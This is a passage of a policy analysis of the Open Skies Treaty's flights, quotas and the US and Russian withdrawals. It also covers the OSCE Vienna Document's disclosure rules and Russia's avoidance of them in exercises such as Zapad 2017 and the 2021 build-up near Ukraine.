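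The visit may last at most 96 hours from the team's arrival to the end of the flight. The host has at least four days' warning that a flight is coming and at least one day's warning of its route. Bell and Wier mention only the second figure when they argue that flights give less notice than satellites, whose orbits are predictable three or four days ahead. They are right about the route, but the host can start hiding things once it knows a flight is coming, before it sees the route. A day is enough to drive a few missile launchers into a shed, but hardly enough to conceal a division with all its vehicles, which was the sort of thing the treaty's founders worried about.

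The crew may not transmit images during the flight. After landing, both states watch the film being sealed in containers, and each may send officials to monitor the other's developing and copying. The host has a right to a complete copy. If the observer takes the film home, it has ten days after leaving the host's territory to develop it. Digital sensors have since begun to replace film. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) dates Russia's first certified digital equipment to 2014. Even if the images were available instantly, a state that became alarmed on a Monday could not have an aircraft overhead before Friday, so the flights were better at tracking a slow build-up than at warning of an attack already under way.

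Both states sign a mission report before the team leaves, and the observer sends it to all members within seven days. The report gives the route, the weather, how much data the sensors collected, and when and where each one was operating, but it does not contain the images. Under the treaty text, a member that wants images has to request copies from the observer, specifying the flight, the sensor and the part of the flight, though accounts of the treaty often imply that all members receive them automatically. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that members pay for these copies. The requesting state must also notify the host, so the host knows both what the observer photographed and which other governments requested copies.

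The treaty is less explicit about sharing data with non-members. Members must use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty", and only members have the right to request copies. But the article on data does not expressly forbid members to pass images to non-members. Whether they may do so depends on how broadly one reads the treaty's purposes, which include monitoring other arms control agreements and managing crises. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which every member has a seat, can adopt further rules on sharing data, but only if no member objects.

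### Who flew over whom

The United States had a passive quota of 42 flights a year, which is the number it had to accept over its territory. Russia and Belarus, counted together, had the same quota. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Ukraine each had to accept 12, and Portugal two. A state's active quota, the number of flights it may make over others, may not exceed its passive quota, so a state that wants to observe others has to accept observation itself. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota. Each pair of states has equal rights to fly over each other, but a state can ask for fewer flights than it is entitled to.

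The treaty's negotiators wrote the first distribution of active quotas into an annex, and it shows what the members wanted from the treaty. The table gives the flights to and from Russia and Belarus.

| State | Flights it could make over Russia and Belarus | Flights Russia and Belarus could make over it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 |
| France | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
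| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey | 2 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 |
| Belgium, Netherlands and Luxembourg (jointly) | 1 | 2 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

No other state had a quota for flights over the United States, so it had to expect only four of the 42 flights it had agreed to accept. NATO members agreed not to fly over each other, although the treaty allowed it, and the distribution contains no flights by one 1992 NATO member over another. Former Warsaw Pact members did receive flights over each other. Hungary and Romania, for example, each received one flight over the other.

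Clear and Block report that the United States took part in more than 30 joint trial flights before the treaty took effect. Russia made the first official flight in August 2002, and the United States followed in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). Members had made 500 flights by 2008. Bell and Wier give a total of 1,426 in early 2019, and the Congressional Research Service counts 1,500 by early October of that year.

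Open Skies was in practice mostly a European arrangement, though people often describe it as a bargain between Washington and Moscow. Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt of IFSH compiled and charted the flights from 2002 to 2019. About 94% went over European states, including Russia, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*. Graef and Kütt's chart shows two main groups observing each other, with the European states on one side and Russia and Belarus on the other.

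Published comparisons vary, but the most defensible estimate is that the United States flew over Russia slightly less than three times as often as Russia flew over the United States from 2002 to 2018. Bell and Wier write "nearly three times" for the treaty's first 16 years. The BBC's *US-Russia surveillance flights treaty under threat* gives a ratio of three to one and counts 196 American flights between 2002 and 2016. Some of these may not have been over Russia, though in 2009 twelve out of thirteen were. A three-to-one ratio would imply roughly 65 Russian flights over the United States in that period. Graef and Kütt's percentage offers a rough check, because 6% of 1,500 flights is only 90, and most flights over Canada and the United States have to fit into that number.

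Russia used most of its quota in Europe, so the United States and its allies did not necessarily get three times as much out of the treaty as Russia did. In the first distribution, the flights between the Western states and Russia were almost even. America's allies also did much of the flying on the Western side. Bell and Wier report more than 500 flights over Russia by the United States and its allies, and the BBC's count suggests that the United States made fewer than half of them.

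The United States did not use all its opportunities either. By 2018 it could make up to 16 of the 42 annual flights over Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. But its two aircraft dated from the 1960s, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said the country had failed to complete about a third of its scheduled missions over Russia in 2017. No state made quota flights in 2018. BITS (2018), a German security research group, explains that Georgia refused to approve any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over its territory. The Commission decides by consensus, so Georgia's refusal stopped the flights for all members. Under the treaty, a state whose quotas are in dispute keeps its quotas from the previous year, but this provision did not keep the flights going. In October 2018, members agreed to resume them in 2019.

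### What the pictures were good for

The best-documented use of the flights is in Ukraine. Bell and Wier write that by early 2014 the United States and its allies had made more than ten flights over Ukrainian and Russian territory, covering thousands of square miles and photographing Russian forces and their movements. European governments could share these pictures with each other without waiting for an intelligence agency to declassify them. The flights did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in March 2014.

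In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian vessels in the Sea of Azov, the United States again flew over Ukraine, with French, Canadian, German, British and Romanian observers on board. Nobody had quotas that year, so the flight relied on a clause that lets two members agree on extra flights. The Arms Control Association notes that the last such flight over Ukraine had taken place in 2014. By default, the images from these flights go to the Commission and so to all members. The 2018 flight needed Ukraine's consent, not Russia's, and since it went over the country that had been attacked, it was probably more useful as a public show of support for Ukraine than as reconnaissance.

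Both cases concern forces in the open. An aerial camera that can barely distinguish a tank from a truck is poorly suited to finding a secret weapons programme. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it knew that American satellites could generally see more than the treaty's cameras. Bell and Wier claim, however, that the aircraft became the best tool available for photographing significant parts of Russia. Aircraft have some advantages, since they can fly below cloud and along a chosen route, but they cannot photograph what is inside buildings.

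### What small states gained

Most members had no reconnaissance satellites. A Baltic government that wanted to know what was happening at a Russian base had to ask Washington, which could decline or describe a picture without showing it. Classified images are awkward to share even among allies, because their sharpness reveals what the satellite can do. Green and Long's problem of secret capabilities does not arise with an Open Skies camera, because the Russians have already inspected it and know exactly how much detail it can record.

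The treaty let such a government choose the target itself. It did not need its own aircraft, because members could borrow one or join another state's flight. A joint flight counts against the active quota of each state that takes part, but only once against the host's passive quota. SWP (2020), a German foreign policy institute, argued that national satellites could not replace the flights because few states had them, and that independent observation was especially important to allies in regions of tension.

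Shared images were also harder to dispute. The United States had lost credibility by making false claims about Iraqi weapons, and Bell and Wier expected Russia to exploit the lingering distrust whenever Washington accused it of something. With an Open Skies image, the accused state had inspected the camera, its officers had monitored the flight, and it held a copy of the image. It could still offer an innocent explanation for tanks in the picture, but it could hardly claim that the picture was faked.

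Commercial satellites have weakened part of this case. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in 2017 that anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allows. A small state no longer needs an aircraft to get a detailed picture of a Russian base. However, an accused state can more easily call a commercial image a fake, because it had no part in producing it. The flights also brought officers from both sides together for several days at a time. Bell and Wier think this contact built trust, which is plausible, although the treaty's history of quarrels suggests that it did not build much.

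### The treaty without its two largest members

The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. The treaty has no end date and still binds the 32 remaining members. They continue to make observation flights, including over Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2026.

The choice of host may reflect how few options remain. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, leaving Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine as the only treaty members outside the alliance. If NATO states still refrain from flying over each other, they can observe only those four. More than a third of all flights up to early 2019 were over Russia, where the remaining members no longer have a right to fly.

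## Why did the United States and Russia leave Open Skies?

On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The United States gave formal notice the next day and left on 22 November. Pompeo accused Russia of breaking the treaty's rules and said it appeared to be using the flights to choose missile targets. Russia denied both charges. It stayed in the treaty for about another year, then left, arguing that the treaty was unbalanced without the United States.

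### The American case

Pompeo's main complaint was that the United States opened all its territory while Russia opened only as much as it liked. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a legal commentary, quotes his statement at length. He said that Russia acted as if it could turn its obligations "off and on at will", and he gave these examples:

- Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of the country. According to Pompeo, Russian officials had suggested that the forces there included nuclear missiles aimed at NATO.
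- It refused flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent states.
- In September 2019 it refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, Tsentr-2019.
- It designated a refuelling airfield for Open Skies aircraft in Crimea, which Pompeo saw as an attempt to make other members treat Crimea as Russian.

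A state that can close an area whenever it chooses will probably close the areas where it has most to hide, so flights over the rest of its territory become less reassuring. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* applied this reasoning to the 2019 exercise, the kind of activity the treaty was supposed to make visible.

Pompeo added that Moscow "appears to use" Open Skies images to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional precision weapons. The Pentagon said only that Russia "may use" the treaty for military targeting. The Washington Times (2020) reported without qualification that Russia was using the flights to plan cruise missile strikes.

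The United States tried to pressure Russia before deciding to withdraw. In 2017 it announced limits on Russian flights over Hawaii, where the Pacific Fleet is based, and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia retaliated by offering American aircraft fewer airfields. In May 2020 Pompeo said the United States might reconsider its withdrawal if Russia returned to full compliance.

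### Kaliningrad and Alaska

Russia imposed the Kaliningrad limit after a Polish observation flight in 2014. A flight from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, could cover at least 5,000 kilometres over western Russia, and the treaty set no separate limit for Kaliningrad. The region covers only about 15,000 square kilometres, but the Polish aircraft flew about 1,500 kilometres over it, according to Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). In *Treaty on Open Skies: Questions and Answers* (2020), the Russian Foreign Ministry complains that foreign aircraft repeatedly crossed Kaliningrad back and forth, which disrupted the region's only international airport and cost a lot of money. The ministry adds that Russia had first asked for restraint, without success.

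The disruption seems to have been real. Richter (2020), in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, rejects Russia's right to impose the limit but accepts that the Polish flight closed the local airspace to other aircraft. However, Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) points out that Russia had approved the flight plan and had its own people on board. The Russians may never have consulted the civilian authorities. It is also unclear why Poland wanted to fly so far over such a small area.

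The ministry argues that 500 kilometres is enough to reach any point in Kaliningrad, and that a single flight can photograph 77–98% of it. Alaska is also separated from the rest of its country and has its own limit, but one flight there covers only 2.7%. Most of this difference is due to size, since Alaska is more than a hundred times as large as Kaliningrad but its limit of 3,000 kilometres is only six times as long. On those figures alone, a flight over Kaliningrad would cover about 19 times as large a share of the territory as one over Alaska, not the 28 to 36 times that the ministry claims. *Crocodile tears*, from the Polish research institute OSW, objects that the limit made full overflights impossible. A single flight might miss up to a quarter of the region, but Russia could not choose which part was missed because the observer chose the route.

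The comparison with Alaska also leaves out that all the members had agreed to the Alaskan limit, whereas Russia set the Kaliningrad limit by itself. The ministry claims that an annex to the treaty and a decision of the Open Skies Consultative Commission allow a state to designate an extra airfield and set a flight distance for it. The Deep Cuts paper, by an American, a German and a Russian, finds no mechanism in the treaty for a unilateral limit.

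Richter agrees, but he doesn't consider the limit a material breach, which in treaty law is a violation serious enough to defeat a treaty's purpose. Washington did not claim a material breach either. It remained bound by Open Skies until the notice period ended, whereas it had suspended its INF Treaty obligations the same day it gave notice of leaving that treaty. Russia's limit over Kaliningrad most likely did violate Open Skies, but the other members lost little information because of it.

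In February 2020 Russia let American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers fly 505 kilometres over the region, which the ministry later called a goodwill gesture. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports two American reactions. James Gilmore, the ambassador to the OSCE, described the flight as "very cooperative". Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, said that a "very slightly longer flight" did not change the basic problem, because Russia still treated its legal obligations as optional.

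Ford was right that five extra kilometres did not amount to compliance, especially as the ministry still insisted that the limit was legal. The flight is better evidence that Russia was willing to negotiate. Gilmore had also said in March that Russia promised to be less reluctant to allow flights over a major exercise. But these gestures probably came too late to matter. In October 2019, according to *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (Graef 2020), President Trump had signed an internal memorandum on withdrawing. Davis thinks Russia may have timed the flight to influence the public debate about the withdrawal.

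Russia also complained about access. The ministry says the United States limited flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres when the treaty required at least 1,160, and required aircraft over the Aleutian Islands to stay within 24 nautical miles of the coast. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Washington also restricted flights over the part of its missile shield in Alaska. Richter considers these limits more severe than the Russian ones that provoked them. The Deep Cuts paper calls the American limits reversible countermeasures, which explains why Washington imposed them, but they still made more territory harder to photograph.

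### The Georgian border, Crimea and the 2019 exercise

The dispute over Abkhazia and South Ossetia arose from a treaty rule that bars flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border. Russia recognised the two regions as states after its war with Georgia in 2008, and from 2010 it applied the rule to its border with them. The United States and most other countries consider both regions part of Georgia, which is a member, so in their view the rule does not apply. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning all Russian flights over its territory, which the treaty also does not allow.

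Very little military information was at stake. The closed strip makes up 0.02% of Russian territory, and suitable cameras can photograph it from outside. But whether the ten-kilometre rule applied depended on whether the two regions were states, so neither side could give way without conceding a point in the larger conflict.

For some years the members avoided a confrontation. The Deep Cuts paper says the United States and its allies used up Georgia's passive quota early in the annual negotiations, leaving Russia no chance to request a flight. This tactic failed in the talks for 2018, which led to the year without quota flights. In April 2018 Russia lifted its ban on the strip but warned that this would last only if Georgia admitted Russian aircraft. Georgia did not, and in April 2019 Russia refused to let a Swedish, German and American mission fly there. But Russia had not requested a flight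 over Georgia that year, so the other members could resume their flights. Sokov notes that Turkey restricted flights over Cyprus because of a similar dispute with Greece. The members tolerated that restriction and could probably have tolerated the dispute over Georgia too.

The ministry complains that Washington never objected to Georgia's ban but condemned Russia for closing a strip ten kilometres wide. The charge of inconsistency is fair, although Georgia was reacting to a dispute that Russia had started.

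The Crimean airfield mattered even less to how the treaty worked. The ministry says that without it, the United States would have accused Russia of hiding its bases in Crimea. According to Sokov, the United States never formally treated the airfield as a compliance issue.

The refused flight over Tsentr-2019 is more serious, given what large exercises can conceal. The ministry says Russia had approved both parts of the flight without changes, and that air traffic controllers stopped the second part on 20 September only because the airspace was too crowded to be safe. Russia offered other dates and extra time, but the observers turned them down.

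Safety is a legitimate reason to change a flight, but not to prevent observation of an area. Moving the flight to another date would have been of little use if the exercise had ended by then. Since 2013, the United States had complained that Russia was refusing flights, including flights over large exercises, by citing *force majeure*, or circumstances beyond its control. This history makes it harder to attribute the refusal to traffic on a single day.

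### Could the flights be both obsolete and dangerous?

The targeting charge is hard to check because the evidence is secret. Ford said he was not free to explain some of the reasons for the concern. He also admitted that such use was "not a violation per se", though he thought it deeply damaging to trust.

Photographing infrastructure was certainly legal. The ministry points out that the United States had insisted on opening all territory, with the Soviet Union in mind. The United States and its allies also did the same in Russia. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the United States and its allies had used the flights to study Russian railways, including how they might carry nuclear warheads, and to photograph the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya.

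Using the photographs to plan missile strikes is harder to defend, since members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes. Washington could have accused Russia of breaking that rule, but Ford's remark suggests that it either thought the argument weak or lacked evidence it was willing to show. William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, claimed only that Russia had used the flights for years to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure and other sensitive sites (Intelligence Community News, *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*). This is plausible, but it doesn't show what Russia meant to do with the pictures. OSW reports that the United States gave NATO confidential information on the subject in autumn 2019. NATO apparently wasn't persuaded, since Air & Space Forces Magazine says the alliance disputed the claim about targeting.

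In 2016, American officers already disagreed about the danger. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports. Admiral Cecil Haney, head of U.S. Strategic Command, called the treaty a critical part of Russia's ability to gather intelligence. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, worried about techniques that could sharpen the images beyond the treaty's limit.

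Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who was responsible for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, answered the same question from Congress differently. The Federation of American Scientists quotes him as saying that the flights were not "a significant concern to our nuclear forces". He wrote that the images were about as sharp as commercial satellite pictures and added only a little to what Russia learned by other means. Defense News' *Pentagon official decries Russian flights over US* (2016) reports that the State Department also defended the treaty after Stewart's testimony.

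Their jobs may explain some of the disagreement. Benedict's missiles were on submarines, which an aerial camera cannot find under water, while Rand's were in fixed silos. Stewart was talking about ports and infrastructure as well as nuclear forces. But Benedict's comparison with commercial satellites applies to ports too, and of these statements, only Rand's gives a specific reason to think the aircraft offered Russia something better.

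Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had access to the classified evidence. In May 2018 he wrote to Senator Deb Fischer that the treaty remained in the "best interests" of the United States despite Russia's record. A month earlier, the State Department had formally declared Russia in violation for the first time. Mattis also wanted to modernise the ageing American aircraft. Two years later Pompeo refused, saying that better sensors would only create more distrust.

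By 2020 the Trump administration was arguing that the flights were both dangerous to the United States and outdated. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial satellite images within seconds and that these met the treaty's original purpose. Critics replied that Russia could download them too. The flights could be both outdated and dangerous only if they gave Russia something it could not get from satellites.

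The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that some officials thought better cameras might help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. Others answered that the cameras were commercially available and took less sharp images than commercial satellites. The aircraft could fly below cloud, which helped America's allies as well as Russia. The United States could have argued more coherently that it had better satellites than Russia and so gained less from the treaty. That could be a reason to leave, but it implies a modest Russian advantage, not the grave threat Pompeo described.

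The Pentagon offered to share more of its own images with allies to make up for the lost flights. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, doubted this would be easy, because officials need time to clear secret images for release and other governments have their own rules for handling them. Satellites could show much of what the flights had shown, but a state accused on the basis of satellite images would have had no part in taking them.

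### Who let the treaty decline?

By May 2020 the Kaliningrad limit was about six years old and the ban on the Georgian strip was ten, so Russia's restrictions alone cannot explain why the United States left when it did. Sokov, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Nonproliferation, thinks the decline began under President Barack Obama. Obama's administration never formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it listed "compliance concerns" year after year. In Sokov's view, it expected Russia to resolve them by accepting every American interpretation and treated Russia's complaints as baseless.

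From 2014 Congress regularly attached conditions to funding for the treaty, and Stewart and Haney publicly criticised the treaty while Obama was still in office. By 2016 his administration was reportedly close to declaring a violation. Sokov describes Obama's policy as procrastination, which Trump replaced with a determined policy of withdrawal. He also observes that American critics of the treaty had adopted the old Soviet objection that openness mostly helps an enemy.

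Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, blames Moscow. He reviews American compliance reports since 1984 and argues that Moscow kept its commitments better when relations were good, but was willing to disregard some of them when it saw the United States as an adversary, which is when arms control matters most. His most important example is a missile that Russia developed secretly in violation of the INF Treaty. OSW also holds Russia responsible, and suspects that Moscow kept up its violations because it expected to benefit whether Washington tolerated them or left and took the blame.

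Ford was defending a withdrawal he had helped to present, and his own review contains an important exception. Russia consistently complied with its agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, including New START, the 2010 treaty limiting them, even after relations broke down over Ukraine. Its compliance with Open Skies did not closely follow the political climate either. Russia closed the Georgian strip in 2010, the year it signed New START, and lifted a height restriction over Chechnya in 2016, when relations were bad. This pattern better fits a government that complied where it valued the agreement and resisted where a rule affected its territorial claims or large military exercises.

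Sokov in turn is too hard on Obama's diplomats, who defended the treaty and helped to secure agreement on digital cameras, and too generous to Russia, which waited nearly six years to offer any movement on Kaliningrad. But he explains the timing better than Ford. Russia's refusal over Tsentr-2019 was a new offence, but Washington had changed more. Mattis had left, and Trump had already withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and the INF Treaty. Pompeo said that the United States would probably have left "long ago" if its allies had not valued the treaty. Russia's violations gave the treaty's opponents a real grievance, but leaving in response was a political choice.

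Explanations of that choice are inferences. Richter attributes it to Trump's growing distrust of multilateral agreements. The Moscow Times (2020) repeats a New York Times report that Trump was unhappy about a 2017 Russian flight over his golf resort in Bedminster, New Jersey. Even if the report is true, it doesn't show how much the flight influenced his decision.

The administration's handling of the notice period suggests that some officials wanted to make the exit hard to reverse. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice to the other members. If it had notified Congress on 21 May, the withdrawal could not have taken effect before March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. The administration ignored the requirement, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president in this way. Sokov doubts that Trump, who expected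 to win re-election, cared much about the timing, but thinks others in his administration and in Congress may have.

### Russia's exit

Russia at first seemed likely to stay. The Foreign Ministry said in May 2020 that the treaty was useful to all its members. Two Russian experts whom Sokov quotes, Yevgeni Buzhinski and Oleg Shakirov, pointed out that only 14% of Russia's flights had gone over the United States, so Russia would keep most of the treaty's benefits after the United States left. In October the members agreed on quotas for 2021 that moved Russia's flights over the United States to Europe.

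But Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov had said in June that the chance to observe American territory was the key condition on which Russia had ratified the treaty. America's departure also meant that Russia could no longer photograph the United States, while America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. In November Lavrov demanded legally binding promises that the remaining members would share treaty data only with each other. He also wanted them to guarantee that Russia could still fly over American bases in Europe.

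The guarantee about bases only restated an existing duty, since members must open all their territory. Sokov thinks the promise about data was not strictly necessary either, because the treaty allowed only members to share the data. But the treaty's wording on outsiders is ambiguous, so Russia had some reason to want the promise in writing. Even a written promise would have been hard to enforce because, as Sokov notes, European governments could still have used NATO's ordinary exchange of intelligence to tell Washington what they had learned, without handing over the original images. The Deep Cuts paper anticipated the problem in March 2020 but left open how to make such a promise credible.

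Russia then made agreement less likely by setting a deadline. On 22 December 2020 it asked the other members to accept its terms by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December but offered to discuss the matter at a meeting already arranged for 25 January. Sokov, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to Moscow, finds the ultimatum baffling because Russia gave up whatever chance it had of persuading them. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting its domestic procedures for withdrawal.

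At the January meeting, the Russian negotiator Konstantin Gavrilov claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had demanded signed promises from its allies to keep passing on the data. *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports his claim but mentions no document that supports it.

Russia still gave the new American president, Joe Biden, time to reverse Trump's decision, which he had condemned. Lavrov said that Russia was ready to reconsider if the United States fully returned. The Russian executive took months over formalities that it had completed within days for the New START extension, which Sokov interprets as deliberate delay. On 27 May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. Its stated reason was that Russia had done nothing to return to compliance, and in April it had told allies that rejoining could "send the wrong message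 to Russia". It may also have wanted to avoid a fight in the Senate, where rejoining would probably have required a two-thirds majority. The Air Force was already retiring its two Open Skies aircraft.

President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June, according to *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021), and its membership ended six months later, in December. The Kremlin said Russia was leaving because the American exit had upset the balance of interests among the members and threatened Russia's security.

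Sokov also infers a political motive, that Russia was unwilling to carry on as if nothing had happened after the United States abandoned another agreement. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, thought Russia wanted to show it would not let others push it around. Russia's concern about the data was probably genuine too, since the ministry had raised it within days of Pompeo's announcement, long before Russia decided to leave. But because so few of Russia's flights had gone over the United States, it was probably objecting more to losing reciprocity than to losing information.

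The Foreign Ministry said Belarus would leave with Russia, but the Arms Control Association still lists Belarus as a member. Belarus could pass its images to Moscow, so the remaining NATO members have the same worry about Belarus that Russia had about them.

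## What does the Vienna Document make states disclose, and how did Russia avoid or end disclosure?

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021. That month it sent the other OSCE states its yearly figures on its armed forces, as the Vienna Document required, although it was massing troops near Ukraine. According to the US State Department (2025), it had sent no further figures as of April 2025.

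The OSCE issued the version now in force, *Vienna Document 2011*, on 30 November 2011, and all 57 OSCE states have adopted it. The Vienna Document became more important after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, because the other states then lost much of their information about Russian ground forces.

### Yearly figures, visits and questions

Each state describes its forces once a year, and the others may visit to check. The description is due by 15 December and shows how the forces are organised, down to brigades and regiments, with each unit's normal location, authorised peacetime strength and major weapons. A state must also declare which new weapon systems it plans to deploy, and report separately on its defence policy, force planning and budget. If it enlarges a combat unit for more than 21 days, it must report the change. It must send a calendar of the next year's larger exercises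 by 15 November.

To check these figures, a few foreign officers can make an evaluation visit to a listed unit and compare what they find with what its government declared. A state must accept between one and 15 of these visits a year, depending on how many units it has, according to the Arms Control Association. An inspection covers an area rather than a unit, and the inspectors look for exercises or troop concentrations that the state should have announced. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, each lasting up to 48 hours, and for Russia that limit applies to all its territory west of the Urals.

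A government can also demand an explanation if it is worried about a rival's unusual and unscheduled military activity, provided the activity is militarily significant and takes place outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. The rival has 48 hours to reply. If the first government isn't satisfied, it can call a meeting with the rival, which other interested states may attend, and then a meeting of all 57 participating states. The full meeting can make recommendations but cannot order troops to return to their bases.

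A state that ignores these duties faces no automatic penalty. Uzbekistan last sent figures on its forces in February 2003, and the United States has responded with reminders and offers of technical help. That mild response may reflect little concern about the Uzbek army, but the document provides nothing stronger against Russia.

### When an exercise counts

States must announce an exercise 42 days in advance if it reaches any one of the figures in the middle column below. If it reaches any one of the figures in the right-hand column, which are equal or higher, the host must also invite observers from all the other states.

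| Forces taking part | Notification | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a parachute assault or a landing by sea or helicopter | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The troop thresholds are lower than those agreed at Stockholm in 1986. They also apply when a state moves and concentrates forces without calling it an exercise. But the rules mainly concern ground forces. A fleet or an air force can exercise on any scale without notice, unless it is working with ground troops or putting them ashore.

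When applying the Vienna Document's troop thresholds, a state counts only the troops in a single activity under a single operational command. Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, reports a long-standing NATO complaint that Russia exploited this rule by dividing large exercises into smaller ones and classing some of them as snap exercises. She writes that each part stayed below the document's limit of 13,000 troops, which is the threshold for inviting observers. A part with 12,000 troops would still have required notification.

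Snap exercises are an exception, as they were at Stockholm. A state does not have to notify the others until the troops start to move, and has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

Suppose a general staff wants to exercise 36,000 troops. The table shows how its duty to disclose depends on how it organises them, assuming that the tanks, vehicles and guns in each part also stay below the thresholds.

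| How the staff organises 36,000 troops | Notice to other states | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| One planned exercise | 42 days | Yes |
| One snap exercise lasting three days | When it starts | No |
| Three planned exercises of 12,000, each with its own command | 42 days for each | No |
| Five planned exercises of 7,200, each with its own command | None | No |

Under a 2012 decision, a state whose exercises all fall below the thresholds should still announce at least one major exercise a year. The US State Department treats this as a commitment, while the Arms Control Association describes it as encouraging states to notify voluntarily. In the last row of the table, the staff could satisfy the decision by announcing one of the five exercises.

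If the staff really splits an exercise, nobody gets to practise commanding the whole force. The staff avoids this loss if the five commanders are in fact following one plan. To prove that they are, an outsider would have to know who was giving orders to whom, and is unlikely to learn that from satellite images or an officer's visit.

Russia defended its snap exercises as surprise tests of readiness and said that notifying other countries would undermine their value. This is partly reasonable, since a warning sent to 56 governments might well reach the units being tested, and the Vienna Document makes an exception for that reason. But the defence does not explain why surprise tests would coincide with a large planned exercise and look like part of it.

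Russia and NATO members both wanted to revise the Vienna Document, but at different times. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. By the time NATO members became willing to negotiate later in the decade, Russia had withdrawn its proposals and insisted that NATO first give up what Russia called a policy of containment.

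### Zapad 2017

Zapad ("West") is a large military exercise that Russia usually holds with Belarus every four years. For the September 2017 exercise, the two governments declared about 12,700 troops, about 300 below the number that would have required them to invite observers. A week before it began, Ursula von der Leyen, then the German defence minister, said more than 100,000 would take part.

The two figures covered different forces. The declared total covered the joint exercise on a set of training grounds in Belarus and western Russia, with most of the troops on the Belarusian side. The high Western estimates also included Russian forces training elsewhere at about the same time, among them naval and air units. Russia said these were separate activities and accused Western governments of scaremongering. The two sides disagreed about which soldiers belonged to the exercise, so counting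 soldiers could not have settled the argument.

Von der Leyen's figure was a forecast and may have been too high. But it is hard to believe that 12,700 covered everything Russia was rehearsing that month, and a total so close to the threshold suggests that it was chosen with the threshold in mind. Belarus voluntarily invited foreign officers, including some from neighbouring NATO states, but a host that invites observers as a courtesy has more control over what they see than one following the document's observation rules.

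Russia sometimes publicized how large its exercises were. For Zapad 2021, its defence ministry announced up to 200,000 participants but treated only a fraction of them as subject to the Vienna Document. A large number impresses foreign governments, but foreign officers who watch the training may notice which units are badly led. The governments that Green and Long studied did something similar when they revealed what a weapon could do but hid how it worked.

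### From the first build-up to the invasion

When Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite the OSCE to send unarmed military and civilian personnel, starting in Odesa, to look into worrying military activity. The forces in control of Crimea kept them out. Russia afterwards declined to report its troops and equipment in Crimea, just as it was already declining to report its forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, so its yearly figures had gaps where its neighbours most wanted information.

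In the spring of 2021 Russia assembled a large force near Ukraine. Ukraine used its right to demand an explanation and called a meeting. Russia refused to answer, saying it had no obligation to. The Kremlin said publicly that Russia moved troops within its own territory as it saw fit. But Russia let a Swiss team inspect parts of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near the Ukrainian border. On 22 April Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that the troops had completed a readiness check and would return to their bases.

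Russian forces gathered again in the autumn. In December several states tried again to get an explanation through the Vienna Document. That month Russia also published demands for a new European security order that would have required NATO to pull back its forces from every country that joined after May 1997.

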